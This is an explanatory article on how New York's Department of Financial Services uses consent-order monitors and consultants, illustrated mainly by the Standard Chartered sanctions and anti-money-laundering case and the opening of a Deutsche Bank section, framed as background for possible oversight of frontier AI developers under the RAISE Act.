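# New York Department of Financial Services monitors and the oversight of frontier AI developers

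## How the Department supervises companies and why they accept monitors

The New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS, sometimes NYDFS) licenses and supervises banks, insurers, money transmitters and virtual currency companies. When it finds that one of them has broken the rules, it often settles the matter through a consent order, a binding order whose terms the company accepts to avoid a contested hearing. Some of these orders require a monitor, an outside firm or person that DFS chooses or approves and the company pays. The monitor tests whether the company now complies, and reports to DFS. According to *NYDFS Monitorships*, by Matthew Levine, who used to run the Department's enforcement work, DFS imposed more than a dozen monitorships on large companies between 2012 and 2018. Most of those monitors had left by 2019 or 2020, but DFS has revived the practice in a few cases since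 2022.

The Department now also has a part in overseeing artificial intelligence. Its Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) will implement New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act), which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Act is aimed mainly at large frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the preceding year. Each must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Much of a monitor's work at a bank is checking whether the bank keeps the commitments in its own documents. Nobody appears to have published a proposal for DIGIT to examine an AI developer or put a monitor inside one. Whether it could do so, under present law or after an amendment, depends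 a good deal on why banks accept monitors.

### The Department and its licensees

DFS opened on 3 October 2011, after the legislature merged the Banking Department, founded in 1851, and the Insurance Department, founded in 1859. It had roughly 1,500 employees and regulated more than 3,900 companies with about $5.7 trillion in assets, according to a note from that autumn by the law firm Jones Day, *The Department of Financial Services*. By February 2025 it regulated fewer but much larger companies. The then superintendent told legislators that there were over 3,000, with nearly $10 trillion in assets (Harris (2025), in *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2026 Executive Budget*). They included more than 1,900 insurance companies, 120 foreign banks, and credit unions, student loan servicers and credit reporting agencies.

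The governor selects the superintendent, who heads the Department and holds its statutory powers. The Department is funded by assessments, which are levies on the companies it regulates, and takes no money from the state's general fund. A New York bank therefore pays for its own supervision whether or not it has a monitor.

The legislature has also kept giving the Department new industries to supervise. In 2022 it added pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that run drug coverage for health plans. Harris reported that within three years DFS had written three sets of regulations for them, hired more than 25 specialists, finished licensing them and begun examinations. DIGIT looks like a different sort of addition. While it was still a budget proposal, Kaitlin Asrow, then the acting superintendent, described it in *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget* (2026) as a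 "stand-alone office supported by DFS".

### Examination and secrecy

DFS learns most of what it knows about a company from examinations, in which DFS itself inspects the company's books, systems and staff. It needs no suspicion of wrongdoing to begin one. Section 36 of the Banking Law, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. Banking Law Section 36*, lets the superintendent examine any banking organisation, bank holding company or licensed lender whenever he or she thinks it necessary or advisable. DFS generally examines each banking organisation at least once every calendar year. The superintendent may extend the interval to eighteen months for a bank with under $1 billion in assets, but only if, among other conditions, the bank did well in its last examination and is not under a formal enforcement order.

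Examiners' questions can cover much more than solvency. Section 36 lists the bank's financial condition, its management's policies, its compliance with the law, and anything else the superintendent may prescribe. At a foreign bank's New York branch, examiners may inspect all the books at any time to check whether the branch has broken any law "and for any other purpose".

DFS has less power to examine companies that are less closely tied to a bank. It can examine a company that owns a tenth of a bank's voting shares, but only to determine the bank's financial condition. To examine a firm that only does business with a bank, it must first persuade a judge that the bank's capital or its depositors' safety requires the examination. DFS can investigate anyone for violations of the Banking Law, but that provision does not extend to other statutes. A company that refuses an examination or investigation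 under the section must pay a penalty for each day it refuses.

Subdivision 10 of section 36 makes examination reports, and the correspondence and memoranda arising from them, confidential and exempt from subpoena, including copies in the bank's own files. Regulators call this material confidential supervisory information. Unless a law specifically authorises disclosure, only the superintendent can release it, after deciding that publication would serve justice and the public advantage. Public.Law's *N.Y. Banking Law Section 646* has a similar rule for money transmitters.

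Defenders of this secrecy usually argue that a bad report could start a run on a bank, and that managers talk more freely to examiners who will not publish what they hear. But a monitor's reports to DFS also look like the kind of correspondence that section 36 protects. This is probably why outsiders know the monitors' work mostly from later consent orders, where DFS describes as much of it as it chooses.

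### Orders and penalties

Section 39 (*Orders of superintendent*, New York State Senate, 2025) lets the superintendent issue five kinds of order. The superintendent can require a company to appear and explain an apparent violation, or to stop practices that are unauthorised or "unsafe and unsound" (banking law's phrase for conduct that endangers the institution). Two more kinds of order deal with shortfalls in capital and reserves. Under the fifth, the superintendent can prescribe how a company must keep its books if their state makes its true condition hard to see. The superintendent can issue these orders only to the types of company that the section names, such as banks, licensed lenders, money transmitters and mortgage servicers.

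Section 44 sets the penalties (New York State Senate, *Violations; penalties*). DFS must give notice and hold a hearing before imposing one. For a bank, the ceiling is $5,000 a day for each violation. It rises to $25,000 if the violation is part of a pattern of misconduct, causes more than minimal loss or brings the bank some gain. The highest ceiling is $250,000 a day, or one percent of the bank's assets if that is less, and applies only if the bank acted knowingly and incurred a loss large enough to threaten its own soundness. For licensed lenders, money transmitters and mortgage servicers, the three ceilings are lower, at $2,500, $15,000 and $75,000.

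These penalties are small for a global bank. One violation that lasts a full year costs at most about $1.8 million at the lowest rate and $9.1 million at the middle one. Yet Standard Chartered, a London bank with a New York branch, agreed to pay $340 million in 2012. Some of the gap must come from the number of violations, since a bank that mishandles payments can commit thousands. But it seems fair to guess that a company that pays so much is paying for something besides relief from section 44 penalties.

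### Whether the law provides for monitors

The word "monitor" does not appear in sections 36, 39 or 44, but DFS has ordered a company to take one without its agreement. On 6 August 2012, in NYDFS's *Order Pursuant to Banking Law § 39*, the superintendent directed Standard Chartered to "submit to and pay for" an on-premises monitor chosen by the Department. The superintendent cited three provisions as authority: the power to examine a foreign bank's branch, the power to prescribe how a company keeps its books, and a provision of the Financial Services Law, the statute that created DFS. That last provision, set out in the New York State Senate's *Assessments to defray operating expenses of the department* (2022), lets the superintendent charge a company regulated under the Banking Law for the cost of examining it and of "special services" performed on its account.

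None of the three provisions describes a private firm that stays for years and has the job of ensuring compliance, and the bookkeeping power fits especially poorly. DFS could still argue that, because it may examine a foreign branch at any time and for any purpose and bill the branch for it, a monitor is just a very long examination by somebody brought in from outside. But the examination power that DFS cited applies only to foreign banking corporations, so even if the argument is sound, it does not obviously help against a mortgage servicer or a virtual currency exchange. Standard Chartered settled eight days later, before the hearing that the order had set, so it never tested the theory there.

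In practice, DFS monitors depend on the company's consent, which avoids the question of whether DFS could impose one on its own. Section 44 penalises breach of a section 39 order or of "any written agreement entered into with the superintendent". Once a company has signed an order that includes a monitor, obstructing the monitor is therefore punishable in the same way as breaking the Banking Law. Section 44 also allows the superintendent to compromise, modify or remit a penalty, which gives DFS wide discretion to accept a lower fine in exchange for other terms.

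### Why companies sign

Suppose DFS finds a serious violation at the New York branch of a foreign bank. The branch needs a DFS license to operate, and its main business may well be dollar clearing, which is settling dollar payments for customers around the world through the American banking system. Standard Chartered's branch cleared about $190 billion a day in 2012. If the bank lost the branch, it would have to route its customers' dollar payments through another bank, quite possibly a competitor.

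Section 40 of the Banking Law, in FindLaw's *Revocation of authorization certificate or license or suspension of activities*, allows the DFS superintendent to revoke a foreign bank's licence after notice and a hearing. The grounds include all those that allow the superintendent to seize a bank. The first one listed in Justia's *When Superintendent May Take Possession of Banking Organization* (2019) is that the bank has violated any law, which is easy to establish against a bank that has just had a bad examination. If depositors or the public need protection, section 40 also allows the superintendent to suspend or limit the foreign bank's activities for up to ninety days, without giving notice or waiting for the hearing.

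The order of 6 August required Standard Chartered to appear on 15 August and show why it should keep its licence, and why its dollar clearing should not stop while the case went on. The bank could have contested the facts at the hearing and gone to court if it lost. But three months without dollar clearing might have driven its customers away whatever a judge later decided, and the accusations would have been public in the meantime. A monitor is expensive and intrusive, but it leaves the branch open, so most managements would accept one in that position. The Department announced a settlement on 14 August, the day before the hearing. Its terms included the $340 million penalty and a monitor for at least two years (Lawsky, 2012, *Statement from Benjamin M. Lawsky, Superintendent of Financial Services*).

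DFS also has reasons to settle, since closing a branch hurts customers who did nothing wrong and the Department might lose a contested hearing. But it does not require a monitor in every settlement. Levine points out that managing a monitor properly takes a lot of time from DFS's enforcement and supervisory staff, so the agency has little incentive to install one unless it thinks the case demands it. In 2022, after the New York branch of the National Bank of Pakistan had shown persistent failings through six examination cycles, DFS fined it $35 million, gave it another year to fix the problems, and kept the option of imposing a monitor later.

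The threat is also stronger against some companies than others. The suspension power in section 40 applies to foreign banks. Money transmitters can lose their licences under a separate provision. A New York-chartered bank faces seizure, which is so drastic that the threat may not be credible in an ordinary compliance case. A company will also give up more to stay licensed if more of its business runs through New York.

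### Consultants and federal monitors

Many DFS orders call for an independent consultant. Like a monitor, a consultant is an outside firm, but its job is usually narrower, such as reviewing a set of past transactions or helping to repair a compliance programme. Sometimes the company picks the consultant itself, which can make the consultant less independent. DFS alleged in its 2012 order that a consultant Standard Chartered had hired under an earlier agreement cut material from its "independent" report at the bank's request. This may help explain why DFS later insisted that monitors answer to the Department.

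The two roles are not always clearly separate. When DFS settled with Robinhood Crypto, a virtual currency business, in 2022, it let a consultant already working for the company become the independent consultant under the order. The consultant now had to report to DFS, which kept the right to replace it after six months. Levine remarks that one might say the consultant was reviewing its own work.

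Federal prosecutors also use monitors, typically under a deferred prosecution agreement. They file criminal charges, hold them for a few years and drop them if the company keeps its promises. A company that breaks its promises risks conviction. The company normally proposes candidates for monitor, and the prosecutors choose among them. DFS needs no criminal charge. It already supervises the company before the monitor arrives and continues to examine it after the monitor leaves.

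### What a monitor order contains

Most of the orders settle the same few points. The examples in the table come from Standard Chartered's orders of 2012 and 2014 (NYDFS, 2014, is the later one) and from the 2012 order against Ocwen, a mortgage servicer. The Ocwen examples rely on descriptions of that order in National Mortgage Professional's *New York State Demands Ocwen Revamp Its Servicing Practices* and in a later NYDFS order. "BSA/AML" stands for the federal Bank Secrecy Act and related anti-money-laundering rules, the subject of most DFS monitorships. Transaction monitoring means the software and procedures that flag suspicious payments for human review.

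| Clause | What it settles | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selection | Who picks the monitor | DFS picks (Standard Chartered, August 2012); the company has 20 days to find one acceptable to DFS (Ocwen) |
| Scope | Which operations the monitor tests | The New York branch's BSA/AML work, including transaction monitoring (Standard Chartered) |
| Access | Where the monitor works and what it may see | On site (Standard Chartered) |
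| Reports | Who gets the findings, and when | Directly to DFS (Standard Chartered); corrective actions within 90 days (Ocwen) |
| Cost | Who pays | The company |
| Term | How long the monitor stays | Two years (both) |
| Extension | Whether the monitor stays longer | Two more years (Standard Chartered, 2014) |
| Breach | What happens if the company fails to comply | Ten business days to answer a notice from DFS (Standard Chartered, 2014) |

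Under the breach clause of the 2014 order, if DFS believes the bank is in material breach, the bank must appear and show that it is not, or that it has cured the problem. Failure to do so in time counts as presumptive evidence of the breach. The bank also agreed that no court or tribunal outside the Department can review any provision of the order. Had DFS imposed a penalty under section 44 without the bank's consent, the bank would have had thirty days to challenge it under article 78, New York's procedure for taking a state agency to court. In exchange for the bank's consent, DFS promised to take no further action over the same conduct, so long as the bank complied and had not hidden other misconduct. The promise binds only DFS, so federal agencies and prosecutors can still act.

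An order can remain in force after the monitor's term ends. The 2014 order lasts until DFS ends or changes it in writing, and for years DFS refused to give companies any formal statement that a matter was closed. Mayer Brown's *New York State Department of Financial Services Issues Policy Statement on Notice* (2025) explains that DFS changed this policy in September 2025, and a company may now ask for a notice that it has satisfied its order. To qualify, at least one examination report since the order must validate the company's compliance, and its most recent examination must have found no violations on the same issues. The criteria do not include a clean report from the monitor.

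## Standard Chartered: a monitor that found new failures

New York regulators had relied on an outside reviewer at Standard Chartered once before DFS demanded a monitor there in August 2012, with poor results. By 2003 they had found weak anti-money-laundering controls at the bank's New York branch. In October 2004 the bank signed a written agreement with the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and the Banking Department, which later became part of DFS. The agreement required the bank to hire an independent consultant to review the branch's transactions from July 2002 to October 2004 for suspicious activity. The bank hired Deloitte, and the regulators lifted the agreement in 2007. In its August 2012 order, DFS alleged that they had done so because Deloitte gave them a watered-down report and the bank gave them false data.

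### The hidden Iranian payments

Until November 2008, American sanctions on Iran allowed a bank in New York to process a dollar payment for an Iranian bank if the payment started at one non-Iranian foreign bank and ended at another. Bankers called this a U-turn. The New York bank had to make sure that each payment qualified, and it relied on the names in the payment message to do so. If the message left doubt, the bank had to freeze the money or reject the payment. Iranian banks were moving large sums and disliked the delay.

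DFS alleged that Standard Chartered's staff overseas got round this by removing the Iranian names before the messages reached New York. If the field for the ordering bank was left blank, the payment system automatically filled in the Iranian bank's code, so employees in London, following a written manual, typed a full stop into the field. As the business grew, the bank built an electronic system with a separate queue for each Iranian client. DFS counted nearly 60,000 such payments between 2001 and 2007, worth at least $250 billion.

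In September 2006, New York regulators asked the bank for twelve months of figures on Iranian U-turns. The bank searched its records for 2005 and 2006 and found 2,626 transactions worth more than $16 billion, but it gave the regulators only four days of data.

The bank publicly disputed much of this, putting the payments that broke American law at under $14 million, according to Mondaq's *Standard Chartered Bank Settles Sanctions Allegations With New York Regulators*. That figure covered only payments the bank considered illegal, while DFS's $250 billion covered all the payments it said the bank had disguised. DFS objected that the disguise kept anyone in New York from checking whether the payments were legal. Many may well have qualified as U-turns, and DFS later conceded that some might have been legal. In the settlement the bank agreed that "the conduct at issue" involved at least $250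 billion, but it did not admit that all of those payments were illegal.

The bank seems to have accepted a monitor fairly early. American Bankruptcy Institute's *Standard Chartered Said to Agree to N.Y. Monitor Demand* relays a Bloomberg report, from the Saturday before the 15 August hearing, that it had agreed to one. The settlement Lawsky announced on 14 August also let DFS put its own examiners on site and required the bank to station staff permanently in New York to audit any money-laundering checks it carried out abroad.

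The parties signed the formal consent order on 21 September 2012. It included the $340 million penalty and a monitor for 24 months. The monitor's job had changed a little since August, when DFS demanded a monitor who would "ensure" that the New York branch fully complied with the anti-money-laundering rules. Under the consent order, the monitor would examine and evaluate the branch's BSA/AML operations, including its transaction monitoring system. This is a more realistic job for an outside firm, which can test a bank's software but has no authority over the people who run it.

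### How the monitor tested the rulebook

The monitor was Ellen Zimiles of the consulting firm Navigant, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Standard Charter to Pay $300 Million to Settle Charges*. Her most important finding concerned the branch's transaction monitoring software, which checks payments after the bank has made them, and had little to do with Iran. Standard Chartered stressed in *New York State Department of Financial Services’ Consent Order* (2014) that this system is separate from sanctions screening, which compares the parties to a payment with lists of sanctioned names.

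Transaction monitoring software raises alerts according to rules called detection scenarios. A scenario might flag a small trading company that suddenly receives ten times its usual volume of payments, or a customer who sends many payments just below some threshold. An analyst reviews each alert and decides whether to report it to the authorities. If a scenario has the wrong threshold or omits a type of payment it should cover, the software raises no alert, so no analyst reviews the activity.

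Standard Chartered's New York branch had set out its scenarios in a rulebook. The monitor collected historical transaction data and tried to test the scenarios by following the rulebook's procedures. The 2014 order contains only a short account of this test. If the rulebook described the software correctly, an outsider with the same data should have been able to use it to work out which transactions the system would flag.

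The monitor could not do this because the rulebook was inconsistent with most of the scenarios the software was running. The problem went beyond documentation, because the monitor also found errors and omissions in the scenarios themselves. As a result, the system had failed to flag a significant number of potentially high-risk transactions, many of them from the bank's branches in the United Arab Emirates and its subsidiary in Hong Kong.

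NYDFS blamed the bank for failing to audit the system adequately or to test it adequately before or after it went live. An internal auditor with the rulebook, the data and enough time could probably have found the problems the monitor found. The bank had not disclosed them before the 2012 settlement (Zagaris, 2016). Given how little testing it had done, it may not have known about them.

This is a good argument for monitors. DFS examiners had found serious problems in their regular 2011 examination. For example, the bank's sanctions filter could not recognise misspelled names, and its New York branch had handed all its sanctions checks to an office in Chennai with no evidence of supervision. But DFS did not mention faulty detection scenarios among the problems found in that examination. Examiners have many topics to cover at each visit, while the monitor could spend months on one system.

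It is hard to judge how bad the failure was because DFS never published the number of transactions the system missed or their share of the total. "Potentially high-risk" means only that somebody should have looked at the transactions. DFS did not allege in the 2014 order that any of them involved money laundering.

The monitor's reports would presumably answer some of these questions, but they are secret. *Standard Chartered* (Scantling, 2017), a public records request on the website MuckRock, asked DFS for the monitor's findings and reports from September 2012 to the end of 2013. DFS refused within days, citing the confidentiality rule in section 36 of the Banking Law. Scantling appealed, arguing that the records were already three to four years old and that the superintendent had the discretion to publish them. Failing that, Scantling asked for redacted copies, or at least a list of the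 withheld documents.

### The 2014 order

DFS treated the problems the monitor found as a failure to carry out the 2012 settlement. In the order of 19 August 2014, the bank agreed to pay another $300 million and keep the monitor for two more years. The second penalty was almost as large as the first, although DFS did not accuse the bank of deceiving anyone this time.

The order also cut into the bank's business:

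- The New York branch could not open a dollar demand deposit account for a new customer unless DFS approved, in consultation with the monitor.
- For payments of $3,000 or more, the bank had to collect more information about who was sending the money and who was receiving it. The branch had to flag payments that lacked certain details and review them under a procedure agreed with the monitor.
- Within 45 days, the branch had to stop processing dollar payments for high-risk retail business clients of the Hong Kong subsidiary.
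- The bank was already dropping many of its small and medium-sized business clients in the Emirates. If it had not finished within 90 days, the branch would have to stop clearing dollars for them too, unless the superintendent granted more time.

The bank could not avoid the suspensions by moving clients to another branch or affiliate.

DFS set no end date for these restrictions, which would stay until the branch's detection scenarios were "operating to a standard approved by the SCB Monitor". This gave the bank a strong reason to repair the software, because every month of delay meant another month without the business. Even a large fine gives no such reason once the bank has paid it. The restrictions also fitted the fault fairly well. The monitor had found that the system was missing risky payments from Hong Kong and the Emirates, so the bank had to stop handling the riskiest of those payments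 until the system could catch them.

The clause also gave a private firm an unusual amount of power. DFS kept final approval of the whole transaction monitoring system, which the superintendent would give in writing after consulting the monitor. But the monitor would approve the standard the bank had to meet for the restrictions to end. The monitor and the bank also agreed on which Hong Kong clients counted as high-risk, and the monitor reviewed the remaining retail business clients there every month to decide whether they needed more attention. If the bank thought the monitor was being unreasonable, it could appeal only to DFS, because it had agreed that no outside court could review any part of the order.

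Two features of the arrangement could have distorted the monitor's judgment. The bank had to "further integrate" the monitor into the repair work, so Navigant would later be judging a system it had helped fix. The bank also paid Navigant for as long as the monitorship lasted, which gave Navigant a financial reason to be hard to satisfy, though nothing public suggests that it acted on this incentive. A consultant whom the bank hires has the opposite incentive, which is to be lenient so that the bank will hire it again.

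If DFS believed the bank had failed again, the breach clause required the bank to show otherwise. After a finding of breach, DFS would regain every remedy it had under the banking laws and could use any evidence it held. In practice, this could put the bank's licence at risk again.

### From two years to six

In July 2015 Standard Chartered hired Navigant for a second monitorship. The bank had a deferred prosecution agreement with federal prosecutors from 2012, and a 2014 amendment added a monitor. According to Department of Justice (2019), the government consented to the 36-month engagement, and the parties later extended it to 31 March 2019. Using one firm for both monitorships presumably saved the bank from explaining the same systems twice, but it also meant that two sets of authorities depended on the same firm's judgment.

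DFS extended its own monitorship again in April 2017. The law firm Orrick summarised the new order in Orrick's *Upon Review, NYDFS Requires International Bank to Continue Independent Monitoring* (2017). DFS acknowledged that the bank had made significant improvements, but kept the monitor until 31 December 2018 and left all the other terms in place. (In later documents DFS refers to this as the 2016 order.)

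A third extension would have been awkward because the bank had already been under a monitor for about six years instead of two. In a second supplemental order, dated 21 November 2018, DFS let the monitorship expire and replaced the monitor with an independent consultant of its choosing. The consultant would stay for up to a year from 1 January 2019, and DFS could add one more year. Standard Chartered told investors in *Expiration of DFS Monitorship* (2018) that DFS had recognised its progress "to the point that a monitor is no longer necessary".

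The change was smaller than the bank's statement might suggest, because DFS still chose the firm and made the final decisions on the repairs. The consultant would advise the bank on the remaining tasks and help DFS review the bank's compliance programmes.

The 2014 business restrictions outlasted the monitor whose approval was supposed to end them. In January 2020, Standard Chartered (2020) announced that the consultant's term had ended on 31 December 2019 and that the restrictions were no longer in effect. The bank did not say who had finally approved the detection scenarios or why this had taken more than five years. Perhaps the repairs were that slow. Banks of this size have old and complicated systems, and by 2018 DFS itself thought the work was substantially complete. It is also possible that nobody at DFS was in a hurry to take responsibility for lifting the restrictions once they were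 in place.

### What the monitor did not find

In April 2019 DFS and the bank signed another order, again about Iran. In that order, the *Consent Order Under New York Banking Law §§ 39 and 44*, DFS found that the bank had processed nearly 15,000 illegal payments, worth more than $600 million, for sanctioned Iranian parties between November 2008 and July 2014. Another $20 million or so in illegal payments involved Syria, Sudan, Burma and Cuba. Most of the money passed through the New York branch. The U-turn exemption had ended in November 2008, so this time the bank could not argue that the payments were legal.

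DFS had a monitor in the bank for the last part of the period. Some of the conduct ended before the consent order of September 2012, but the rest continued after it.

| Conduct | Dates | Relation to the monitorship |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payments of more than $150 million for a Dubai company that was a front for an Iranian petrochemical firm | November 2008 to June 2012 | Before |
| Online banking payments of more than $275 million from Iran and four other sanctioned countries | June 2009 to mid-2014 | Began before, continued during |
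| Payment instructions by fax from Iran to the Dubai branch | Staff noticed the risk in late 2009; the bank blocked such faxes in May 2014 | Began before, continued during |
| Dubai branch's policy of opening dollar accounts for some small businesses with Iranian owners | Until the end of 2013 | Began before, continued during |

The overlap between the violations and the monitor's term was probably small by value. Standard Chartered (2019) said in its announcement that the vast majority of the violations occurred before 2012 and none after 2014. DFS did not divide the total by year, but it found that several dozen illegal payments went through New York as late as 2014. So the gaps in the bank's controls stayed open during the monitor's first years, even if customers in Iran were using them less.

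The bank's staff knew about both channels. In March 2012, compliance staff discovered that dozens of clients had used the online platform from Iran to reach their dollar accounts. The bank's IT personnel replied that they could block Iranian internet addresses "if the business agrees". Two senior sanctions officers had the authority to order the block immediately, but they spent the following months trying to persuade the business managers. The bank did not fully close online access until July 2014.

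The fax problem was even simpler. Faxes from Iran often carried the country code +98 in their header, and employees suggested several times in 2010 that the Dubai branch check for it. A draft policy would have required staff to sample the headers, but a senior sanctions officer in London dropped that requirement after the business staff complained about the work. The bank finally blocked the faxes in 2014, which took less than a week.

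DFS credited the discovery to its own investigation, which it had begun in 2013, and did not mention a contribution from the monitor. The most likely reason the monitor missed the problem is that it was responsible for the New York branch. By the time a payment reached New York, it looked like an ordinary transfer from a customer in Dubai, and the fax header or internet address that showed its origin had presumably stayed in Dubai. To find the problem, the monitor would have had to go there and ask how payment instructions came in.

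It is still a little surprising that the monitor did not get good answers about Dubai. According to Orrick's summary, the monitor's mandate covered the branch's sanctions compliance as well as money laundering, and the case had begun with Iranian payments that arrived through London and Dubai. The monitor had also noticed that many of the transactions the system missed came from the Emirates. The public record does not show whether the monitor asked about Dubai and got poor answers, or never asked.

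The bank had meanwhile been assuring DFS that it had solved the problem. In November 2011 it told the Department that it had significantly enhanced "all areas" of its sanctions compliance since 2007, and in the summer of 2012 it described further improvements. DFS concluded in 2019 that the bank's confidence had been unjustified.

The 2019 order included a penalty of $180 million, which brought the bank's payments to DFS since 2012 to $820 million. The order was part of a wider settlement in which the bank paid $947 million to American agencies and £102 million to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. DFS kept the consultant in place rather than impose another monitor, and required the bank to submit plans for sanctions compliance and management oversight within 90 days of the consultant's departure. After that the bank would report to DFS on its progress every six months for two years.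 The bank also promised never to rehire the two senior sanctions officers or a senior executive who had known about the online banking risk.

DFS gave the bank credit for cooperating and for the changes it had made since about 2014. This is some evidence that the monitorship worked, since the illegal payments stopped in 2014 and the controls improved while the monitor was there. But DFS and other agencies were also investigating the bank's Iranian business in 2014, and new senior staff had since arrived, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to the monitor. The Federal Reserve, which had its own orders against the bank from 2012 and 2019, did not end them until 26 February 2026 (Federal Reserve Board, 2026).

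### Deloitte and the rules for consultants

DFS also pursued the consultants that Standard Chartered had hired itself. In the August 2012 order, it had accused Deloitte of helping the bank mislead regulators during the review of 2004 and 2005. Its best evidence was an email in which a Deloitte partner said they had drafted a "watered-down version" because certain material was "too politically sensitive for both SCB and Deloitte".

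DFS and Deloitte's financial advisory arm reached an agreement on 18 June 2013. As International Accounting Bulletin reported, DFS found that Deloitte had removed a recommendation from its final report, mainly because Standard Chartered objected to it. The recommendation concerned how banks could manipulate "cover payments", which are interbank transfers whose messages may leave out the customers behind the payment. DFS also found that a senior Deloitte employee had sent Standard Chartered two reports on money-laundering problems at other client banks. Both contained confidential supervisory information, so sending them broke section 36 of the Banking Law.

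Deloitte agreed to pay $10 million and to stay out of certain work at DFS-regulated institutions for up to a year. It responded that DFS had found no evidence that the firm knew of, aided or concealed any violation by the bank. That finding was much milder than DFS's 2012 allegation that Deloitte had apparently aided the bank's deception. Deloitte also said that the ban covered only engagements that needed DFS's approval, and that most of its work did not need it.

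The more lasting result was a set of rules. DFS announced that it would apply them to every independent consultant that wanted it to approve or retain them. Zagaris lists five main requirements:

- The consultant discloses the work that it has done for the bank in the previous three years.
- The contract between the consultant and the bank includes a declaration of the consultant's independence.
- If the two disagree about a material matter, they tell DFS.
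- The consultant keeps a record of any recommendations that the bank does not carry out.
- DFS meets the consultant regularly, at least once a month.

These rules might have helped in 2005. Under the third, Deloitte and the bank would have had to tell the regulators that the bank objected to the recommendation on cover payments, and the regulators could then have asked to see the recommendation. The rules do less about the consultant's financial incentives, because the bank still pays the consultant and may hire it again later for other work.

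DFS used the Deloitte terms as a model when it suspended the accounting firm PwC in August 2014 over an altered report at another bank.

### The fight with Promontory

Promontory Financial Group was harder to deal with. It had advised the bank on sanctions from 2009, and in April 2010 the bank's lawyers hired it to find and review past payments involving sanctioned countries. Promontory earned $54.5 million from this project, and another $12.4 million from other work for the bank between 2007 and 2014. DFS had relied partly on Promontory's results to determine the scope of the bank's misconduct for the 2012 settlement. In September 2013, DFS opened an investigation of the firm. It took sworn testimony from seven current and former employees and published a report on 3 August 2015.

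DFS concluded that Promontory had shown "a lack of independent judgment". As Zagaris recounts, DFS found many changes that made the reports more favourable to the bank, some requested by the bank or its lawyers and some made on Promontory's own initiative. At the request of the bank's counsel, Promontory replaced the label "potential violations" for one group of transactions with a long and much vaguer one. A managing director had the heading "New Potential Violations" changed to "Highlights of Changes". Promontory also left out some timelines that would have shown violations increasing. According to Courthouse News' *NY Slams Consultant Over Chartered Scandal*, DFS quoted a senior analyst who thought it most important to finish the project without jeopardising the firm's relationship with the bank.

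Promontory replied that DFS had misconstrued a few emails. It had reviewed about 131,000 transactions worth more than $590 billion, and it pointed out that two years of investigation had found "no substantive errors". It had also hired the economist Daniel Fischel, who argued in Compass Lexecon's *NY State Department of Financial Services Investigation of Promontory Financial Group* (2015) that consultants and clients commonly work together on such projects and that this is compatible with good practice.

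This defence is partly right. A consultant has to show drafts to the client, at least to catch mistakes, and some corrections will make the client look better. But a report can have every number right and still mislead a regulator, who will look more closely after reading a heading about "potential violations" than one about "highlights". DFS complained mostly about changes in wording like this, so the lack of numerical errors does not really answer its complaint.

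DFS does not license consultants, so it could not threaten Promontory with the loss of a licence. Instead, it used the secrecy rule in section 36 and announced that it would refuse Promontory access to confidential supervisory information. A consultant can do little regulatory work at a New York bank without that information, so the decision in effect shut the firm out of such work. Promontory promised to challenge it in court as "regulatory overreach".

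The two sides settled on 18 August, fifteen days after the report. In NYDFS's *In the Matter of Promontory Financial Group, LLC*, Promontory agreed to pay $15 million and, for six months, to accept no new engagements that required confidential supervisory information, though it could continue its existing ones. It also promised to document any change it made to a report for DFS at the suggestion of a client or the client's lawyers. DFS promised that after the six months it would not use the findings in its report as a reason to deny Promontory access to such information.

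Promontory conceded that, in certain instances, its actions had not met the Department's "current requirements" for consultants, but it did not admit that it had lacked independence. The word "current" made this easy to concede, because Promontory did the work between 2009 and 2011 and DFS drew up its rules in 2013. Promontory's lawyer said the firm had insisted throughout the negotiations on avoiding the words "independence, integrity and autonomy".

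DFS had its own reasons to compromise. Zagaris points out that the settlement spared it a court challenge to its authority to make findings against a firm it does not regulate. The case was also embarrassing for DFS. Lawsky, its former head, had by then left to start a consulting firm, and Promontory's lawyer argued that DFS should hand the investigation to somebody else because any action against Promontory would benefit him.

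All of DFS's remedies tied the consultants more closely to DFS. That helps if a consultant wants to please the bank. But a firm that meets DFS every month, and that DFS can shut out of the market by withholding confidential information, may also be reluctant to tell DFS that a bank is doing well or that the Department is asking for too much. After this and other disputes, the American Bar Association's criminal justice section adopted a resolution calling for monitors to be independent of the government as well as of the company.

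## Deutsche Bank: repeated orders and overlapping monitors

Standard Chartered had one DFS monitor for about six years. Deutsche Bank, Germany's largest bank, signed three DFS orders between April 2015 and January 2017, each of which required a monitor. Two more settlements, in 2018 and 2020, brought its payments to DFS to $1.58 billion in just over five years. MLex's *Deutsche Bank's Epstein, Danske settlement flashy for regulator* (2020) called the bank a "recidivist bank".

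DFS often punishes conduct that ended years earlier, so repeated orders alone don't show that the monitors achieved nothing. A fair test has to start with when the misconduct happened and which monitor, if any, was in the bank then.

### Five settlements

The April 2015 settlement concerned LIBOR and similar benchmarks, which were averages of the interest rates at which banks said they could borrow from one another. Traders who stood to gain from a higher or lower benchmark had influenced the rates Deutsche Bank submitted. Good Jobs First's *Violation Tracker Individual Record* lists a $600 million payment to DFS, the dismissal of certain employees and a monitor. Deutsche Bank (2015) announced that it had already physically separated the staff who submitted rates from the traders and created a new group to oversee submissions.

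The second settlement, in November 2015, was about sanctions. Deutsche Bank had cleared nearly $11 billion for customers in Iran, Libya, Syria, Burma and Sudan, and had hidden their involvement from its own American staff, much as Standard Chartered had done. According to Banking and Finance Law Daily (2015), it advertised its "OFAC-safe" payment handling to sanctioned customers (OFAC is the Treasury office that administers American sanctions). DFS made the bank dismiss six employees. It was also to appoint a monitor for one year (Zagaris, 2015).

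The 2018 settlement covered foreign-exchange trading. Orrick's *NYDFS fines global banking firm $205 million for alleged FX violations* (2018) describes traders who coordinated with competitors in chatrooms to move prices. DFS seems to have accepted written plans for better controls without requiring a monitor.

| Order | Conduct | DFS penalty | Monitor's scope | Chosen by | Term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
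| April 2015 | Manipulation of benchmark interest rates, 2005–2009 | $600 million | Compliance reforms after the manipulation | Not given in the 2017 order's summary | Not given in the 2017 order's summary |
| November 2015 | Hidden payments for sanctioned customers, 1999–2006 | $200 million | BSA/AML and sanctions programmes affecting New York business | DFS | One year |
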